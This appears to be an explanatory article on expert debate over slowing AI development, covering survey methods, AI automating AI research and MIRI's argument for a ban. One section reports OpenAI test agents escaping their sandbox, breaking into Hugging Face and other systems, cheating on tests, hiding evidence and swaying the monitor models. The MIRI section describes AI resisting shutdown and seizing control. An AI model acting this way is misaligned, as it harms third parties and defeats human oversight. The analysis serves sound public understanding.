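# Expert views on how fast AI should progress and whether to slow it down

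## What it means to speed up, slow or stop AI development

AI researchers, company leaders and commentators disagree about how fast AI should progress. Some want development to stop, others want it slower or are content with its present course, and some want it faster. By September 2026, the tech industry itself was divided. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, described several chief executives who had publicly supported a coordinated slowdown and others who resented the suggestion that their companies could not keep AI safe by themselves.

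### The vocabulary of the debate

The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Hardly anyone proposes slowing the development of narrow tools such as spam filters.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Surveys define it in different ways, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the definition used. The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter notion in its surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet many definitions of AGI without being able to replace plumbers or surgeons. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields.

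A person's timeline is their estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Their risk estimate, often called P(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. People define "comparably bad" differently, so two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind.

Much of the recent argument depends on the idea of recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The paper credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and says people have used it inconsistently ever since. On the loosest definition, any technology that contributes to its own improvement qualifies, which would cover most of industrial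 history. The narrower definition, which is the one that matters for the pace of AI, is that AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this could happen across a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, not only in one program rewriting its own code, provided that each cycle's gains increase the capacity for gains in the next.

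### From a ban to acceleration

Positions on pace can be ordered by how fast their holders want AI capabilities to improve, from a ban at the slow end to acceleration at the fast end. A ban prohibits some kind of development with no end date, though it may name conditions for being lifted. A pause also stops some kind of development, but for a set time or until a condition is met. A ban with achievable conditions is much the same as a pause with very demanding ones. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower rate. "Pacing", a word that came into use in 2026, means deliberately limiting the rate of frontier progress so that safety work can keep up. On the current course, competition and money determine how fast companies go. Acceleration means removing obstacles or adding resources to make progress even faster.

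On its current course, AI development is getting faster. In Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. Returning to the earlier rate would therefore be a slowdown, but progress would still be very fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described one of his proposals as a move from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

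A single scale also doesn't show what would slow down. At least four things could, and a limit on one can leave the others unaffected.

Training larger models is the most familiar target for a slowdown, but a cap on the size of training runs would remove only one source of progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

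A slowdown could also target the use of AI for AI research. Amodei has proposed an international "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself, and he ranks it among the hardest agreements to reach. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard offered a simpler rule, reproduced in Willison (2026), under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he argued that a company that claims to want one could follow this rule and does not.

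Limits on public release keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and give outsiders time to run tests, but the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. Limits on chip production are the slowest to take effect but the broadest, because AI companies need chips to train models, run experiments and run the models that assist their researchers. If training stopped while chip factories carried on, computing power would pile up unused, and progress might jump when training resumed. Such a stockpile, whether of computing power or methods, is called an overhang.

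People seldom specify in public which of these they mean. "Nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means," the technology critic Ed Zitron complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*. That is a little too harsh on Amodei, whose September essay set out concrete steps. But most of those steps, such as tests before release and outside evaluators with offices inside the companies, are ways to monitor development, and would slow it only if somebody acted on what the evaluators found.

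### Three separate questions

People who argue about the pace of AI development are often answering different questions. One is whether a slower pace would be better if everyone slowed equally, which depends on what would be lost by waiting and what could be done with the extra time. Another is whether a single company or country should slow down while its rivals carry on, which depends heavily on who the rivals are and how close behind they are. A third is whether governments and companies should now build tools for slowing down, such as ways to verify that a competitor has stopped, in case anyone wants them later.

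In their post, Favaro and Clark say that slowing AI development to gain time would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They do not think one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much, because it would change who is in front without producing the wider deliberation they want. They also say a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They still want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and they commit Anthropic to research on the verification this would need. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

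These positions are consistent, though the combination is convenient for a company that intends to keep developing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider the post a genuine call to slow down. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a reader who sees the headline "AI company calls for slowdown" would need to check which of the three questions the company has answered.

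Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe the gap between the first two answers. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each gains by pressing on whatever the other does, so both press on. If that is the true situation, verification will not be enough, because a company that knew its rival had stopped would still want to race ahead. Companies would also have to face penalties for continuing. Favaro and Clark's conditional promise fits a different game, in which each developer prefers to hold back as long as the others do, and the main obstacle is that nobody can be sure the others will. It matters which game the leading companies and governments are in, but their own assurances are weak evidence.

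A person might also think that delay would cause too many deaths to be worth it, even if everyone slowed equally, and still want a working way to slow or stop AI development in case they are wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

No profession has the pace of AI as its subject. At least five groups have some claim to expertise, and they know different things.

Large surveys usually reach researchers who publish AI papers. These researchers understand the methods, and nobody selected them for their opinions on risk. But many work on narrow technical problems and have no special practice in forecasting or judging policy.

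Employees of AI companies see results months before anyone else does. They also tend to hold shares in their employers, which gives them a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. AP describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI has said it will not list this year. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have nonetheless signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, so financial interest alone cannot explain staff views on a slowdown.

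Safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to control them. They have thought about the dangers for longer than most, but many chose the field because they were already worried, so their high level of concern is harder to interpret. Policy specialists know more about treaties, enforcement and how states behave, and may favour a slower pace in principle but doubt that anyone could bring it about. Commentators, including independent scientists and industry critics, have fewer ties to AI companies and so less access to their data.

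These groups overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before publicly criticizing its safety standards and leading the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. Tom Cunningham, who was lead author on the paper about the economics of self-improvement, works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and investigates incidents at AI companies.

Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so their report shows roughly how far experts agree. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no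 specific policy recommendations.

### AI systems doing AI research

Two developments in 2026 changed the debate. The first was that AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read them.

By Anthropic's count, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

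Research involves more than writing code, and the evidence that AI can do the rest is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

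In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a human had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to propose the next step. A separate model, which was shown how each session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. The models are useful because they can often improve on researchers' mistakes, but they are some way from being able to direct the research.

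In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is automated. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and no measured area had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that AI systems help rate the work of AI systems.

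None of these numbers measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. Tom's Hardware noted that, in the June post, Anthropic did not distinguish gains due to self-improvement from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post a "bait and switch", arguing that it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

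Cunningham and colleagues try to close this gap with a model. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability), *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers and machines find further improvements, and *C* for the capabilities of AI systems. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. AI progress then feeds on itself when

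$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The second term measures a new feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. If the sum exceeds 1, the growth rate keeps rising even without additional researchers or training hardware. If the sum is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding both.

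One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to test whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a figure of about 9%, so on this estimate AI does speed up AI research, but not by enough.

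Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic concedes they may, the true return is probably below 9%. But the return has been rising, and under the model it could still cross the threshold soon. The result is also only limited reassurance, because the calculation tests whether progress would accelerate with outside inputs held constant, and companies are adding computing power rapidly. AI can therefore be speeding up AI research a good deal, as Anthropic claims, without any self-sustaining acceleration.

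### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second development was a security breach. On July 21, 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in a sealed environment had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and at least one other company, Modal Labs. The agents did this without being told to, because they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026), and investigators found that they had cheated on tests and tried to hide or erase the evidence.

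The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. They also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI and obtained credentials that exposed some of the company's internal data. OpenAI called the episode the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

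The public account has gaps. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into its offices for a few days, and limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report covers the full two months in less depth. METR also relied on AI models to analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models.

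Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, told interviewers that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that AI development might need to be paced while society adapted. Other responses had little to do with pace. Kokotajlo complained that a corner shop needs more paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI needs to run thousands of agents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wants companies to be legally required to report such incidents.

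The incident is only weak evidence about the most extreme risks, because agents that pursue a high test score are very different from agents that set out to seize power. It is much stronger evidence that OpenAI, one of the leading developers, could not contain its systems or promptly notice that they had got out. It also suggests that a slowdown should cover more than public release, since this happened during OpenAI's own testing, where a rule that only delayed release would not have applied.

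## What surveys of AI researchers show about the preferred pace

Most survey data on the pace researchers want dates from before the events of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the figures on pace. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning when AGI should arrive.

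Only one survey came after the break-in at Hugging Face. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The earlier, larger surveys found no majority for any pace.

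Response rates ranged from 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey to 4% in University College London's. The 4% figure comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where the group defends its own methods and criticises University College London's.

| Survey | When | Respondents and response rate | Question on pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, from Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%), of whom 675 answered this question | Which rate of global AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic? | Slower 34.7% (4.8% much, 29.9% somewhat); current speed 26.9%; faster 38.4% (22.8% somewhat, 15.6% much) |
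| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 (10% before exclusions) | The same | Slower 34%, including much slower 9%; current speed 29%; faster 34% |
| University College London | Summer 2024 | 4,260 (4%) | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | Disagree about 40%; agree 29% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 (about 10%) | When should we build AGI? | Safety researchers mostly "eventually, but not soon"; 36% of industry staff for rapid development |
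| Cybernews, from Playtech and Sandle | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | Should frontier development slow down or stop? | Slow down nearly 40%; slow down or stop more than half |

### A change of pace for every project at once

AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress "over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Each respondent saw only a random selection of the survey's questions, and 675 answered this one, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results.

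Overall, 38.4% of respondents preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. With 675 answers, the margin of error on that 3.7-point lead is more than 6 points, so the survey does not show which view is more common among AI researchers. Four in five respondents chose one of the three middle answers. Among the rest, "much faster" outnumbered "much slower" by three to one.

The survey told respondents to assume that all projects would change speed equally, so their answers don't reflect concerns about rivals getting ahead. A researcher who thinks slower progress would be safer, but fears that a slowdown in the United States would put China in front, would oppose an American slowdown but could still answer "somewhat slower". The 34.7% figure is therefore evidence on the first of the three questions about pace, whether slowing would be better if everyone slowed equally. It probably overstates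 support for one company or country slowing down alone. The size of the overstatement depends on how many respondents worry about races, which AI Impacts did not ask about in connection with pace.

But the same instruction could also have the opposite effect, making the 34.7% understate support for the kind of slowdown that people actually propose. "All projects" includes software that reads X-rays and the respondent's own research, as well as the next frontier model. Hardly any advocates of a slowdown want one that broad, but respondents had no option to slow only frontier development. A researcher who would like OpenAI and Anthropic to take longer over their next models might still answer "current speed", because the alternative would delay everything else too. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear which is bigger.

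Feeling optimistic about a slower world is also different from supporting a policy to bring it about. AI Impacts did not mention treaties, licences or inspectors. Someone could prefer slower progress and still oppose every available means of getting it, perhaps because they distrust the governments that would be in charge. It is harder to imagine someone supporting a measure that would slow all AI equally without preferring slower progress, so the answers are better read as an upper limit on support for any particular measure of that kind.

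"Current speed" is also an ambiguous answer, because the speed keeps changing. Most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought that their own area of AI had seen more progress in the second half of their time in it than in the first, and Anthropic estimates that progress has sped up since then. A respondent who chose "current speed" because they wanted the speed of October 2023 would now have to support a slowdown, while one who chose it because they were content to let AI take its course would not.

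Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about speed. In 2023, 70% told AI Impacts that society should give safety research higher priority, and Portfolio reports 72% for the second survey. Clearly, many people who want more safety work do not want slower progress. They may think the two can proceed together, or that doing safety work well requires better systems. The safety question is also much easier to say yes to, because respondents don't have to give anything up.

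### Little movement by the end of 2024

For its second survey on pace, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 in the same five leading conferences and one journal as before. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time; AI Impacts' own 2023 survey and University College London's were both larger.

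The two camps were now level at 34% each. (The three shares in Portfolio add up to only 97%.) The faster camp had lost about four points since 2023, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. Even if all 1,580 respondents had answered the question on pace, a drop of that size would be about the largest that chance could plausibly produce, and in 2023 only about a quarter of the sample had answered it.

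The share of researchers who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. This change is harder to attribute to chance, although again only a quarter of the sample answered the question. Since the total share who wanted slower progress did not grow, those who favor a slowdown seem to want a larger one than before.

These results were about 21 months old when they appeared. They predate all the 2026 evidence about AI systems doing AI research, as well as OpenAI's loss of control over its agents. Anyone who cites the survey today as proof that researchers are evenly divided is describing opinion in December 2024. Opinion may not have changed much since then, but the survey doesn't measure whether it has.

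### Rejecting full speed without asking for a slowdown

University College London's Department of Science and Technology Studies surveyed AI researchers to compare their views with the public's, using questions from representative surveys of the UK population. About 40% of the researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 29% agreed, and about three in ten did neither.

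The 40% who disagreed may include many people who don't want a slowdown, because "as quickly as possible" is the top of the scale. A person who thinks the present speed is about right should disagree with it, and so should a person who wants somewhat faster progress but not the maximum. The figure therefore doesn't show that researchers were more cautious in University College London's survey than in AI Impacts'. If everyone had answered with perfect consistency, only AI Impacts' "much faster" group, 15.6% in 2023, would have had much reason to agree. Almost twice that share agreed, so some respondents presumably took the phrase to mean simply "quickly".

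Other things may have affected the answers. The survey found "a sense of technological inevitability", and people who think nobody can change the speed of AI progress may not have a view on how fast it should be. Researchers also wanted greater care with training data and worried about who sets research agendas. Both concerns are reasons to reject haste, but neither requires AI capabilities to improve more slowly. For example, a company could take more care over copyright and consent while training larger models.

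Field asked respondents which statement best described their position on when to build AGI, rather than how fast AI should progress. The options, from slowest to fastest, were never to build AGI, to build it "eventually, but not soon", to build it "soon, but not as fast as possible", and to pursue "more powerful and more general systems" at full speed.

These options do not form a clean scale. The last one refers to more general systems rather than AGI, so both a researcher who wants AGI tomorrow and one who wants rapid progress but never expects AGI could choose it. "Eventually, but not soon" may express a wish or only a forecast. This is a problem in Field's sample because only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods could produce AGI at all. Field also set a high bar by defining AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best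 human scientists. Someone could want present-day chatbots to improve quickly and still not want AGI of that kind soon.

Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, in which Field also took part. People in industry were more divided. Field gives 36 as the number who preferred rapid development, but this must be a percentage, as the sample did not contain 36 people from industry. The percentages Field reports for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The 36% would then be five people.

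The sample is too small for the split by profession to be more than an illustration. The split fits the expectation that people who chose to work on the dangers of AI want more time, but it cannot show how large the difference is or whether safety researchers outside that programme would have answered the same way. Field concludes that there was little consensus within or between the professions.

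The three surveys' questions match so poorly that a researcher could seem to hold different views without changing her mind. Suppose she is happy with the current course and thinks AGI would be a good thing to have in about ten years. She would answer "current speed" in the AI Impacts survey, which puts her in the middle. In the University College London survey, she would disagree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, which could be misread as support for caution. In Field's survey, she would hesitate between "eventually, but not soon" and "soon, but not as fast as possible", depending on whether ten years counts as soon.

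None of the three questions covers what should happen if rivals refuse to slow down, or whether governments should prepare ways to slow AI.

### A majority in October 2026

Nearly 40% of respondents to the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and more than half wanted either to slow it or to stop it. This means more than one in ten wanted to stop it, an answer that AI Impacts had not offered.

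Support for slower progress was 34% in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 and a majority in the Cybernews survey of October 2026. Some of this difference may reflect a change of opinion after the events of the summer, but the two surveys also had different respondents and asked different questions. AI Impacts asked about all projects, while Cybernews asked about frontier AI. Most academics don't work on frontier AI, so a slowdown there is easier for them to support. Comparing the two surveys cannot separate the effects of these causes.

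The small sample is a problem by itself. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be almost 10 points in each direction. The true share behind "nearly 40%" could then be anywhere from about 30% to almost 50%, and a result would have to be close to 60% to establish a majority.

Where the respondents came from matters more. Playtech describes them as researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, preprints included. This tells us who could take part but not how they were sampled, and it admits someone with one unreviewed manuscript alongside people who have led the field for decades. The margin of error does not apply unless Cybernews invited people from a known list and knows how many declined, because it covers only chance variation between random samples. It does not measure whether those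 who chose to fill in an online questionnaire resembled those who didn't, in a week when a possible slowdown was in the news almost daily.

There is some evidence that the sample was not mostly people who fear AI. About 48.5% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 29% expected it to be bad. However, 26% said that recursive self-improvement already exists. Anthropic has found no area of its own research that runs with full autonomy, though it has more reason than most to publicize one. The respondents who said so were probably using the term loosely, and they may have interpreted "slowing" loosely too.

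The Cybernews result is thus a hint that opinion has shifted, which makes a proper survey worth running. To find out whether it has, somebody would need to repeat AI Impacts' question with the same wording and recruitment method.

### Who did not answer

Critics have long suspected that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer AI Impacts' surveys than those who don't. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* reports that the first survey, in 2016, was controversial from the start because the people who ran it were themselves concerned about human extinction from AI, and the most optimistic researchers might not have bothered to reply. About a fifth of those invited replied that year. The response rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so this bias could be larger in the later surveys.

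AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection among respondents to its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, invitees who were offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, which should have brought in people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction.

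AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is the best evidence that people with a cause to promote did not produce the overall figure. Only about 10% of respondents described the topic as a particular interest, which puts a rough limit on how many safety campaigners took part.

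This is a good defence of the risk estimates, but it does much less for the figures on pace. A median of 5% can stay the same even if quite a few more pessimists reply, because it depends only on the person in the middle. The split between 38% and 35% is far more sensitive to who replies. If the faster and slower camps were equal in size among all the invited authors, an 11% higher response rate from the faster camp (say 16.6% against 15%) would be enough to produce the 2023 result. Differences of that size are common. AI Impacts found that women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84% of it. Nobody knows whether people who want faster progress are more likely to answer surveys than people who want it slower.

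The direction of the bias is unclear. AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that expert surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Such researchers might well want faster progress. If both effects are present, they will partly cancel out, but this can't be assumed.

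AI Impacts strongly criticizes University College London's survey, which it cites as O'Donovan. It says that the surveyors chose their population in a way that outsiders cannot check, do not appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The low response rate is certainly a weakness. At 4%, the 4,260 answers imply more than 100,000 invitations, and even a very large sample can be biased if the people who reply are unusual.

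The complaint about exclusions is less persuasive coming from AI Impacts, which dropped 472 of the 2,052 replies (23%) to its own second survey. It did so because it had invited those people by mistake, but University College London may have had reasons too. In the University College London survey, 40% disagreed with full speed and 29% agreed, a wider gap than any AI Impacts found on pace. If opinion were evenly split, people who reject full speed would have to be 38% more likely to reply than people who want it to produce that gap. That is possible at such a low response rate, but it requires a stronger bias than the 2023 AI Impacts result does.

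All the large surveys also probably include too few researchers from frontier companies, a problem that reminders and payments cannot fix. AI Impacts finds its respondents through conference and journal papers, and it acknowledges that frontier-company researchers are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. These researchers know the most about how fast the frontier is moving, and a slowdown would affect their work first. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition shows that a good number of insiders want the industry to slow down, but it cannot show what share of them do because it counts only supporters.

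### How far wording moves the answers

AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to random parts of its sample, and this has had large effects on forecasts. In 2023, one group named the year in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their answers put it 17 years away. Another group gave the probability of HLMI by certain fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

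The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. It is hard to see how automating an occupation could take another 69 years once machines could do all its tasks better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. A similar gap appeared in the second survey, where the dates were 2042 and 2098.

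There is no reason to think that preferences about pace depend any less on wording, but AI Impacts asked about them in only one form. A survey could easily test this by giving a random half of the sample the question with the instruction about all projects and the other half the question without it. The difference would show how much the fear of races keeps researchers from favoring a slower pace. A similar split between "global AI progress" and "frontier AI" would show whether respondents protect their own work when they answer. Either experiment would add more to the debate than a few thousand more answers to the existing question.

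The format of a question affects the answers, as does its wording. People asked to agree or disagree with a statement tend to agree slightly too often, which would make University College London's 29% slightly too high. Offering five options, as AI Impacts did, avoids this but encourages people without a firm opinion to pick the middle one. Some of the 27% who chose "current speed" may have had no view, since they had no option to say so.

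Answers also depend on whether a survey raises the topic itself. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' second survey, which asked about the risk directly, half of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. These results are compatible, because researchers can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main concern. Every survey result on pace comes from a direct question, so it is unknown how many researchers would bring up the speed of AI development unprompted, and the number may be small.

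### Researchers and the public

Surveys that compare researchers with the public suggest that the public is less enthusiastic about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also found researchers more positive than the British public about the benefits, although both groups worried about disinformation, cybercrime and the use of data. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of forecasts, the public predicted less progress than the experts did on 71% of the questions. The median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts said 18%. These findings don't establish what pace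 the public prefers, because people who expect few benefits may want AI to slow down, while those who expect little progress may see little need for it. If asked directly about pace, the public, like researchers, would answer differently depending on whether the question mentioned rivals, a complete stop or only the most advanced systems.

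## The case for stopping

The best-known argument for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI. In September 2025 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their conclusion, which they limit to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to imagine what AI will be able to do in a few years, but easy to predict that people will by default lose control of a superhuman system.

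MIRI's online essay *The Problem* makes the same case. It argues that developers cannot choose what a superintelligent system would aim for, that its aims would probably conflict with human survival, and that nobody could correct a first failure. It concludes that nobody should build such a system until this changes.

### Aims that nobody chose

Developers write the procedure that trains a modern AI system, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well. Nobody can reliably identify a goal from those numbers or set them to produce a chosen one. Training rewards only what a system does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

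MIRI compares AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but people ended up pursuing stand-ins for this, such as sweet and fatty food. These served them well until they invented junk food. MIRI expects AI training to produce similar stand-ins, which match the developers' wishes during training but depart from them once the system is capable enough to have new options.

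Present-day models seem to count against this, since they mostly do what users ask. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic claim more powerful models do so more often, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. MIRI replies that training a tiger not to eat you doesn't make it care whether you live. This is a fair point about how little good behaviour proves, but it shows only that a system's aims are unknown, and MIRI's argument requires those aims to be wrong.

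The weaker claim has support inside the companies. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

### From wrong aims to extinction

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean persistently acting to bring about a particular outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does when it switches plans after an opponent blocks one. MIRI does not assume that AI systems have feelings or desires. Companies want AI that can finish long, complicated tasks, and MIRI argues that such tasks require this persistence.

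A system with almost any aim will achieve more if it stays switched on, keeps that aim and controls more resources. People could threaten all three by shutting it down, retraining it or building a rival. They also use land and energy that the system could put to other purposes. The system could therefore cause human extinction without malice, even as a side effect, if rapidly multiplying factories gave off more heat than living things could bear. MIRI thinks people would lose any contest with such a system, because one that thought ten thousand times as fast as a person would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that the need for experiments would slow the system down.

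Some people take hope from the economic law of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented cars. The law shows that trading is better than not trading, but a much stronger party can also take what it wants.

The possibility that a system with slightly wrong aims would leave people alive is harder to dismiss. MIRI compares possible aims to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. But developers train a system on human writing and correct its behaviour rather than drawing its aims at random, so the share of conceivable aims that would be fatal is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one. MIRI's evolution analogy is a stronger argument, but one analogy is not enough to justify near-certainty.

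### A single attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. MIRI argues that this will not work for superintelligence, because many of the important problems do not appear in systems too weak to take over. A weak system with bad aims does best by behaving well, so testing it reveals little about a stronger one. The first informative test would come when a system had a real chance to seize control, and if it did so, nobody would be left to fix the problem.

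AI companies are betting that they can improve alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) step by step. They look for and correct faults in each generation of models, and hope to use those models to make the next generation safer. Some evidence supports this view. In the break-in at Hugging Face, systems well short of superintelligence misbehaved, people survived the failure, and outside researchers could study it. The limited success of Anthropic's agents on a problem in alignment research also supports it.

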